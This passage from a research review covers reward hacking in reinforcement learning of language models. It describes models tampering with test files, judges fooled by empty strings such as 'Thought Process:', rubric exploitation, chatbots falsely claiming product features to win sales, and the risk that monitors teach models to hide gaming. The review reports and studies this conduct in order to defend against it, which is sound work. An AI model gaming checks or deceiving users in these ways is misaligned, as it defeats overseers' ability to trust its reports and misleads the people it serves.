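The result held in two other small model families. Longer runs of 800 steps showed no growth in either, but the test on the Llama model was weak and would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time. The training was also mild. In the main experiment, neither test suite improved accuracy on the other MBPP tasks by more than 2.9 points, so gaming had little progress to undo.

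### How training tolerates random errors

The evidence that training can tolerate checker errors is clearer when the errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with corrupted test results. With probability p, they swapped passes and failures for a whole group of responses to the same problem. They drew new random errors each time a problem came up.

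Reversing a whole group reverses the sign of every GRPO weight in it. Leaving aside a separate penalty for badly formatted responses, the average weight is therefore

(1 − p) × clean weight − p × clean weight = (1 − 2p) × clean weight

The verifier here makes both kinds of error at rate p, so TPR − FPR in the formula for expected reward equals 1 − 2p. At p = 0.2, the average push is therefore 60% as strong as without noise and still in the right direction. At p = 0.5, pushes in the two directions cancel out.

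The model trained on clean results scored 89.0 out of 100 on 90 other problems. Error rates up to 20% lowered the score by less than 1 point, and a 30% rate lowered it by about 2 points. The score fell sharply at rates of 40% and above. These figures are averages over a few runs. At a 20% error rate, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the results don't establish a safe limit.

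Reversing results for single responses lowered the final score more than reversing them for whole groups at the same 10% rate. The scores were 86.3 (from only two runs) and 88.3 respectively, against 88.4 for clean training. An error on a single response changes how it ranks against the others in its group, which is what GRPO learns from.

As an independent measure, the researchers scored the models with MBPP's original tests, the same kind of tests that accepted wrong programs in Zhang's audit. The experiment therefore shows that a model can still learn to pass those tests when their results are randomly corrupted, but not whether its programs are correct.

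The same study also tested non-random errors. The researchers had another language model predict whether each program would pass the tests, and used its predictions as the reward. With a 30-billion-parameter predictor, the trained model's score peaked at 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter predictor, it peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the predictor's reward kept rising. This looks like overoptimisation, although each predictor was used in only one training run and the two also differed in accuracy.

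The broader claim that cheap verifiers are good enough is based on experiments with model judges, not answer checkers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues used these judges to mark answers to medical, legal and financial questions against rubrics, without controlling the judges' error rates. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, as the judge scored on average 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best verifier tested. Its estimated grading costs were 98.8% lower than those of the expensive judges that supplied the final scores.

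A verifier's overall agreement with the expensive judges can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76 against those judges. (F1 combines the share of accepted items that are right with the share of right items accepted, and 1 is perfect.) Training Qwen3 8B with Gemma's marks worked well, but training it with its own marks left it worse than before, for reasons the study does not establish.

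### Whether problems share the same wrong answer

A verifier error can be perfectly predictable and still not spread if it works on only one problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated the effect of the number of problems an error works on, using a network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. With only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one, such as 56 and 11 for 7 × 8. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the number of errors constant.

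They compared the results with a case in which training can't change the hacked share on any problem. At the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective,

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

and every accepted answer is multiplied by the same factor. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 2% of the time. With β = 0.5, the optimum raises these to about 42% and 8%. The wrong answer is now four times as common, but it still makes up one-sixth of accepted answers.

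In real training, all the problems share the same weights, so when a checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the update can make that answer more likely on others, and a rejection can make it less likely. In a simplified version of their theory, Li and colleagues find that this effect makes the wrong answer more likely when the share of problems where it is accepted exceeds the model's current pass rate. If it is accepted on 60% of problems, for example, the effect favors it until the pass rate reaches 60% and works against it above that. The rule leaves out other effects of about the same size, so it is only a rough guide.

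The starting network had an accuracy of 44.1% and a hacked share of 12.8%. The table shows the results after training with two standard optimisers, which turn gradients into weight updates.

| Optimiser | Problems accepting the same wrong answer | Hacked share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1 of 64 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| Adam | 64 of 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |
| Plain gradient descent | 1 of 64 | 5.1% | 92.6% |
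| Plain gradient descent | 64 of 64 | 100% | 0% |

With Adam, the final hacked share averaged 16.0% across ten runs but ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting value. With sampled GRPO, the hacked share fell by 10 percentage points when the errors were scattered and rose by 66 points when all the problems shared the same error. Larger updates made gaming worse under Adam, and at the two highest learning rates the hacked share grew even when the errors were scattered.

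Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the dependence on how many problems shared an error. This is strong evidence that the dependence comes from shared weights, at least in this tiny network. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had taught the network the wrong answers that would be accepted, so it didn't discover them itself.

### Does the kind of error explain the disagreement?

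The studies differ in much more than their error rates, as the table shows. The last column gives the result of each training run, and the independent measure listed for that run was not used in it.

| Study | Error rate | Kind of error | Independent measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | 5% to 50% | Random, drawn afresh each time | Uncorrupted MBPP tests on other problems | Loss under 1 point up to 20%, large from 40% |
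| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | Not controlled | Errors of model judges, pattern unknown | Three expensive judges | Some cheap judges near the best, some harmful |
| Zhang | About 15% of accepted programs failed extra tests | Persistent, mostly specific to one task | Extra tests on other tasks | Loss of 0.2 points, no growth in hacked share |
| Li and colleagues, scattered errors | 1 of 99 wrong answers per problem | Persistent, different on each problem | Exact accuracy | Hacked share fell |
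| Li and colleagues, shared error | 1 of 99 wrong answers per problem | Persistent, same on every problem | Exact accuracy | Hacked share rose on average, to 100% with plain gradient descent |
| Helff and colleagues | Not reported | Any correct list of trains passes | Strict check after renaming | Gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Not reported | The same tampering works on every puzzle | Original puzzle | Two of eight models gamed it, more after bad examples |

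Studies disagree partly because some errors are random and others are learnable. The strongest evidence that training tolerates errors comes from random ones, which no response can reliably trigger. In the two studies with the most severe gaming by language models, a single trick worked on every problem. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, overall error rates, and even the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), poorly predicted whether training slowed, levelled off or collapsed.

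This account is too simple to explain Zhang's experiment. The errors there were persistent, so a model could have learned to exploit them, but the hacked share didn't grow. Li and colleagues suggest that the errors were too specific to individual tasks to reinforce one another. They haven't tested this explanation on language models, and it only partly fits the results, because scattered errors usually declined in their own experiment but held steady in Zhang's.

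Weak optimisation pressure could also explain Zhang's result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, clean training on MBPP raised Qwen3 8B's score by about 40 points, partly through better formatting, whereas Zhang's models gained less than 3 points on MBPP. With stronger optimisation or a longer run, the models might have found more to exploit.

Gaming also depends on the starting model. In *Countdown-Code*, the exploit was available on every puzzle, but six of eight models did not use it until fine-tuning gave some of them a few examples. A learnable error makes gaming possible, but whether a model learns to exploit it during training depends on how often the model already produces the exploit and how many problems reward it. None of these studies varied all of those factors in the same language model.

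### Predicting when gaming takes over

If a loophole is known, developers may be able to estimate how long they can train before the model exploits it widely. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of gaming as the first training step at which at least half of sampled responses exploit a loophole. They recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with two known loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

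Instead of simulating the model's weights, SimHack tracks the probabilities that a response to each problem is correct, games the tests, or does neither. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of responses and then adjusts the probabilities. Adjustments for one problem also affect others, much as they would in a real model, where problems share weights. SimHack fits the adjustment rule to recorded runs, then repeats the simulation many times to estimate the range of steps at which gaming is likely to begin.

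In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset for the larger one under eight new training recipes, which differed in features such as problem order and learning rate. For each recipe, they compared the predicted median onset with the median onset in real runs.

| Basis for the prediction | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
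|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

If the real median onset were step 200, an error of 11.3% would be about 23 steps. SimHack probably beat five real runs because onset varies so much from run to run that five give a noisy estimate. The rank correlation covers only eight recipes, so its exact value is uncertain.

A higher rate of gaming before training did not always lead to an earlier onset of gaming during training. Sampling more responses per problem made gaming start earlier, as did ordering the problems from easy to hard. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to search for safer orderings of the same problems, and real runs with the chosen orderings lasted 96.6% longer before gaming took over.

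SimHack can make these predictions only for a known loophole, and it needs a detector for that loophole and earlier runs on the same pool of problems. Even if exploitation starts later, the loophole remains.

### Defences with measured effects

The most direct defence is to make the check stricter. This worked in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, where the strict check removed the incentive to list trains. In Zhang's experiment, replacing the original tests with the extra ones removed the 8.37 points of inflated reward but barely changed the models' ability, so a clearly more accurate reward can improve the trained model little or not at all.

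An audit before training can help developers with limited time choose which tests to repair first. Zhang's audit predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives, including some caused by faults in the extra tests.

Li and colleagues' results suggest first fixing verifier errors that are shared across problems. They started with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers per problem, one that was the same for every problem and one specific to each. Removing the shared error led to 98.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% after removing the same number of problem-specific errors. With a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so it could not be used to tell which repair had worked.

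Khalifa and colleagues used hidden tests to help detect gaming on HumanEval, but did not compare training on hidden tests with training on visible ones. They acknowledge that hiding the tests would block the tampering in *Countdown-Code*, and that other exploits might then appear. Hiding a weak test suite also does not stop wrong programs from passing it by accident, as in Zhang's experiment.

A composite reward combines several checks into one number. The original reward in *Countdown-Code* combined the test result with a formatting check, and models gamed it because neither part detected tampering. Khalifa and colleagues added a penalty p for tampering, so a genuine solution earned 1, one that passed by tampering earned 1 − p, and a failed response earned 0. They compared this penalty with several other defences on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

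| Defence | Gaming | Puzzles genuinely solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% in the final test | Collapsed |
| Strict warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder warning in the prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Telling the model to game during training, then dropping the instruction | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for tampering | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
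| Removing bad examples before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78% |

The strict warning reduced gaming but left the model unable to solve the puzzles, so the rate of gaming alone is a misleading measure of success. Removing the bad examples worked best, but it requires a reliable way to identify them. Larger penalties also reduced gaming outside the training environment, cutting the share of flagged solutions on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

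The largest penalty tested, 0.75, still left tampering with a reward of 0.25. GRPO can amplify this reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the reward's size when no other response earns one. If one of eight responses tampers and the other seven fail, the tampering response gets a weight of about +2.6, the same as with no penalty. If another response in the group solves the puzzle, that response gets about +2.6 and the tampering response only about +0.3. The penalty therefore works best on problems that the model can sometimes solve. A penalty of 1 would remove the remaining incentive.

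Penalties also depend on detecting the gaming. In *Countdown-Code*, every exploit changes a file, so a simple comparison with the original detects them all. Deng and colleagues warn that in environments where detection is harder, adding a monitor to the reward can teach a model to hide its gaming. The wrong programs in Zhang's study had no comparable sign to detect. They looked like honest attempts, and only better tests could show that they were wrong.

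## Training experiments with model judges and rubrics

A program can check a number or run a test suite, but it can't tell whether medical advice is complete or whether two differently worded explanations mean the same thing. For such tasks, developers often use a language model as the judge. It can recognise a right answer in almost any wording, but the wording can also affect its judgement.

### How a judge produces a reward

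In the simplest setup, the judge's prompt contains the question, a reference answer and the response. The judge outputs "yes" if the response's final answer matches the reference and "no" if it doesn't, and the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Generative judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, while discriminative judges give the verdict directly.

A rubric reward combines several such verdicts, one for each weighted criterion. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Response A warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests asking a pharmacist. Response B says the same but adds that naproxen would be fine instead.

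| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can weaken some blood pressure drugs | 5 | First half only | First half only |
| Suggests another painkiller | 3 | No | Yes |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 2 | Yes | Yes |

A strict judge gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.5. But B is the worse answer, because naproxen belongs to the same family of drugs and carries a similar risk. The rubric rewards any suggestion and has no criterion that penalizes bad ones.

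A lenient judge that accepts half of the first criterion gives A 0.7 and B 1.0, so the model earns no extra reward for learning the missing half. A strict judge would fix this, but B would still score higher than A.

### More accurate judges that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based answer checkers with model judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. They started with a static test of 8,000 answers to maths problems, which GPT-4o had labelled right or wrong.

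Answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were almost always correct, but the checkers also rejected many correct answers. A checker from Hugging Face rejected 5% to 12% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers, depending on the dataset. On a separate set of science questions, it rejected 53% of correct answers. One rule-based checker rejected 45° because the answer key had π/4.

The researchers then gave model judges only the answers that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters and no special training accepted 49% of the correct answers among them, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning it for the task raised these figures to 62% and 73%.

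Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty, using either the checker alone or the checker backed up by a judge. The table gives average scores on maths benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives scores on a science benchmark. The other judge in the first row was the 1.5-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, and in the other two rows it was general-verifier, a published judge.

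| Training problems | Checker alone | Checker and other judge | Checker and fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

A judge could therefore help, especially in science, where the checker missed more correct answers than anywhere else. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model judge mattered most when answers were hard to verify. But the fine-tuned judge did worse than the other judge every time, despite its better static results. In science, training with it left the model slightly below its starting score of 36.4.

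These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show the worst of the decline. On DeepScaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's scores for the same model fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of gibberish. In one case where the right answer was 0.3, the judge interpreted the model's answer as {0.3}, a set containing that number, and accepted it. The experiment is graded 4 because the researchers kept training after the independent score had begun to fall.

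The researchers also tested the judges with 13 types of trick answer. These fooled the fine-tuned judge 18.8% of the time on average, up from 12.3% before fine-tuning. Single symbols fooled the original judge 23.6% of the time, but the model trained with that judge never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect the model was too weak to do so.

xVerify, a discriminative judge with 3 billion parameters, accepted only 0.4% of the trick answers. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for 550 steps. Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative judges for this reason, but the evidence is one run that ended only about 100 steps after the step at which the fine-tuned judge had failed. xVerify was also larger than the fine-tuned judge and was trained on different data, so the form of its verdict may not explain the result.

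### Accepting an answer with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler exploit that emerged in a failed training run. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Although the judge had reference answers and training included a KL penalty, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 further questions, 94% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all its responses.

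The researchers then tested ten strings with no real content, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and "Solution", on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average over all strings and question sets | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
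| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, an existing specialised judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, the repaired judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

To make the repaired judge, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model responses down to their first sentence, which was usually just a lead-in to the solution. They labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM. The new judge agreed with people about as well as Multi-sub RM did, so its added resistance did not come just from rejecting more answers. But Multi-sub RM already resisted most of the strings, so the extra examples account for only the last part of the improvement over an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B.

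Zhao and colleagues do not report a training run that used the repaired judge, so the repair is at grade 2. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge also improved on a static test, but it then failed in training.

Some common precautions were unreliable. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter judges accepted more empty answers than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five of its verdicts, which can all contain the same mistake, raised its error rate on grade-school maths problems from 12.8% to 87.6%.

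Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more. On the same problems, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero, although on general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when large judges can see the question, they tend to solve it themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response.

This may explain why the two studies disagree about Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted only 1.2% of Huang and colleagues' trick answers. Huang and colleagues left the question out of their standard prompt for judges without special training, but included it in their prompt for fine-tuned judges. This difference may also account for some of the weakness they attribute to fine-tuning.

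### Training against a weak and a strong rubric judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from Scale AI, measures both kinds of fault seen in the ibuprofen example: the judge's mistakes (verifier failure) and gaps in the rubric (rubric-design limitations). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) or GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge) to grade answers against the rubrics. The four main runs otherwise used the same settings.

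A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics but was not used in training. On responses written before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly marks criteria worth 100 points as met, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 40 of those points, the rate is 40%.

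| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise even if gaming doesn't, because marking errors make up a larger share of new credit as real improvements run out. The panel's scores are clearer evidence. With the weak judge, the panel's medical score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced a similar rise in the exploitation rate, of about 25 points. This study is also at grade 4, by the same reasoning as for Huang and colleagues.

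A test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this drop as a quarter of the gain, but by its own figures it is about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge credited it when the response met only some of them, as the lenient judge did in the ibuprofen example. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response had only implied or left out, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or text on the same general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred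 in nearly the same proportions for both.

### Knowing when to stop without a panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also developed a measure that needs only the model being trained. They sampled ten responses to each question with the rubric in the model's prompt, then calculated the probability the model assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

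The self-internalization gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four runs, but the weak judges' reward was at or near its highest at the end of training. In the weak-judge medical runs, where training stopped made little difference to the panel's score. Stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best score, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The measure can't detect omissions in the rubric, because its target is responses written to satisfy that rubric.

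### What a stronger judge could not fix

The researchers looked for those gaps by asking the panel to compare responses from before and after the strong-judge medical run. The panel's three models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

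| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Overall quality still fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. In GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell by 0.95 points in medicine with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

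Quality may have fallen because the rubrics mainly rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Criteria of this kind carried about 90% of the weight, while those that checked for errors or unwanted content carried less than 9%. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train with a rebalanced rubric to see whether quality held up.

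The ratings without a rubric also depended on the judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. That seems a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a judge with different instructions might have penalised the longer answers less. On HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers were shorter, its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

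Two newer methods are meant to reduce rubric exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step. This could make it harder for the model to learn tricks that exploit a fixed set of criteria, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, and presents this as a complement to methods that act during training.

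### Whether a panel of models is independent

Like an ensemble of reward models, a panel of judges helps little if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 10% of unmet criteria. All three will accept the same unmet criterion only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single judge, if their errors are identical.

If a panel member shares a training judge's errors, the Scale AI experiment would miss some gaming, because an exploit that fools even one panel member doesn't count towards the exploitation rate. The three panel members come from different companies, but one of them, GPT-5.4, comes from OpenAI, as do both training judges. On responses from before training, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on at least 95% of criteria. This agreement could mean that all three are accurate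 or that they share mistakes.

Comparisons with people can help tell these apart. For the Scale AI study, medical and science experts made about 3,200 judgements in each subject on whether a response met a criterion. The macro-F1 scores below measure agreement with these experts by averaging the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
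| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The paper treats these results as support for its claim that the exploitation rates are conservative, but the panel matched the experts no better than the strong training judge did. When the two disagree, the panel may be wrong, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation in the strong-judge runs may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The large gap between the weak-judge and strong-judge runs is harder to explain as ordinary disagreement.

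The experts also marked responses from older GPT-4 models, not from the models trained in the study. Huang and colleagues' use of GPT-4o has the same limitation, because the two people who checked 1,000 of its labels, and agreed closely with them, saw only labels for ordinary answers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o accepted the word "Solution" as a correct answer to 40.1% of grade-school maths problems. In Huang and colleagues' main run, GPT-4o's marks fell as the training reward rose, which shows that it detected the exploits there, but it could have missed others.

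Researchers can avoid relying on a panel by deliberately biasing the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a rubric judge and train a model against it. They can see when the biased reward diverges from the intended one and how easily the model discovers and exploits each bias. This makes the onset of gaming much easier to identify, but only for biases the researchers thought to add.

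## Training experiments with simulated outcomes and simulated users

A judge scores the text of a response, but advice often matters because of what people do after reading it. A simulation can continue past the conversation to a purchase, a vote or a changed booking and compute the reward from that outcome. It can also play the user, so a model can practise on thousands of simulated customers instead of real ones. These rewards may still be easy to game. In two simulated shops, training on one outcome made chatbots more honest, while training on another made sales pitches slightly less honest.

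### Rating advice after seeing the result

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS, whose theoretical basis is that people should see the consequences of advice before they rate it, in a simulated shop. Each case has three products, and each product has a price and eight features. The chatbot sees all this information. The customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, sees at most the prices and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The simulation then runs in this order:

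1. The customer asks about the products, and the chatbot answers.
2. The customer thinks over the conversation and either buys a product or leaves.
3. A world model, also Llama-3.1-70B, reports the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. Only then does the customer say whether this chatbot or one from a second shop gave better service.

The researchers also collected immediate feedback, which skips step 3, as a baseline to represent ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained on 10,000 comparisons, using them either to fit a reward model for PPO or directly in DPO. In the main version of the method, called partial hindsight, customers learn only about the product they bought.

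The independent measure, true utility, is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that does not meet their requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In one example from the paper, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution.

| Customer's choice | Price | Resolution | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
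| Television A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438/1,860 = 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not stated | −1 |
| Television C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that product B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought product B. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended product C.

The next table gives average results for Llama-2-7B on simulated customers, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

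| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. Because no customer can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought an unsuitable product. On average, customers would have done better by buying nothing. The 0.18 from partial hindsight is better than it looks, because the best possible score is 0 when no product meets the requirement.

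The effects also appeared outside shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise invented information, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training with hindsight.

### The same chatbots with real customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbots they had trained from Llama-3-8B using DPO. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Participants then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

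| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Partial hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings before the outcome were almost equal, so a shop that collected ratings only at the end of each chat would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The study is unusually direct evidence that training with simulated outcomes can help real people. However, the participants were not spending their own money, and the study covered only ten shopping scenarios with chatbot replies written in advance. It is grade 3 because the researchers used an independent measure but did not increase the optimisation pressure or plant an exploit.

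They also did not test whether a chatbot could learn to exploit the simulator. The closest experiment, in the appendices, replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the much smaller model being trained. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but stayed positive, which shows some tolerance for an inaccurate simulator.

The training setup left little opportunity for such a search. The simulator supplied the comparisons beforehand, and the chatbot then trained on them or on a reward model fitted to them. The simulator therefore gave no feedback on any new trick the chatbot found during training, though the chatbot could still exploit errors in the reward model.

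The appendices include one failure that the reward could encourage. In the dishwasher case described earlier, the chatbot concealed a cheaper suitable model, and true utility was 770/950, or 0.81. With oracle hindsight, the customer would have the full information and see the omission.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the simulated customers' preferences matched people's. In all ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 participants. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the result is also compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%.

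### When the sale itself is the reward

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model reads an Amazon product description and writes two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini plays twenty shoppers with different personas, who each choose one of the pitches. Rejection fine-tuning then trains the model to write the pitch that most shoppers chose. A second method, text feedback, also trains it to predict the shoppers' thoughts about the two pitches.

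The other tasks work the same way, with campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies and posts based on news articles. Purchases and votes are simulated outcomes, while the "likes" used to reward the posts are a simulated user signal.

This is mild optimisation. If fine-tuning exactly reproduced the effect of choosing the preferred of two responses, the KL divergence would be log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19 nats, by the formula for best-of-n sampling. Fine-tuning on a limited set of examples may move a model further. The prompts also told the models to stay faithful to the source material.

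The paper's summary gives these results:

| Task | Competitive gain | Increase in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation 22.3%, populist rhetoric 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation 188.6%, encouragement of harmful behaviour 16.3% |

The gains are in how often a trained model wins contests against an untrained one, not in sales, votes or engagement. A gain of 6.3% means winning 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. The increases in harmful content are relative to the starting rates, some of which are very low. The sales and elections rows also combine results from different training runs. For example, the 6.3% comes from rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from text feedback.

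GPT-4o judged each harm by answering a separate question. For sales, the question was whether a pitch involved unfair or deceptive commercial conduct. For disinformation, it was whether the text contained numbers missing from the source, so this measure misses other falsehoods. El and Zou checked 20 of GPT-4o's answers to each question by hand and found F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.91 for four questions and 0.75 for the one about unsafe encouragement.

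The table below pairs gains and harms from the same run. The last two columns show the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged.

| Run | Win rate | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Unsupported numbers | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% |
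| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Unsupported numbers | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Unsupported numbers | 7.78% | 5.53% |

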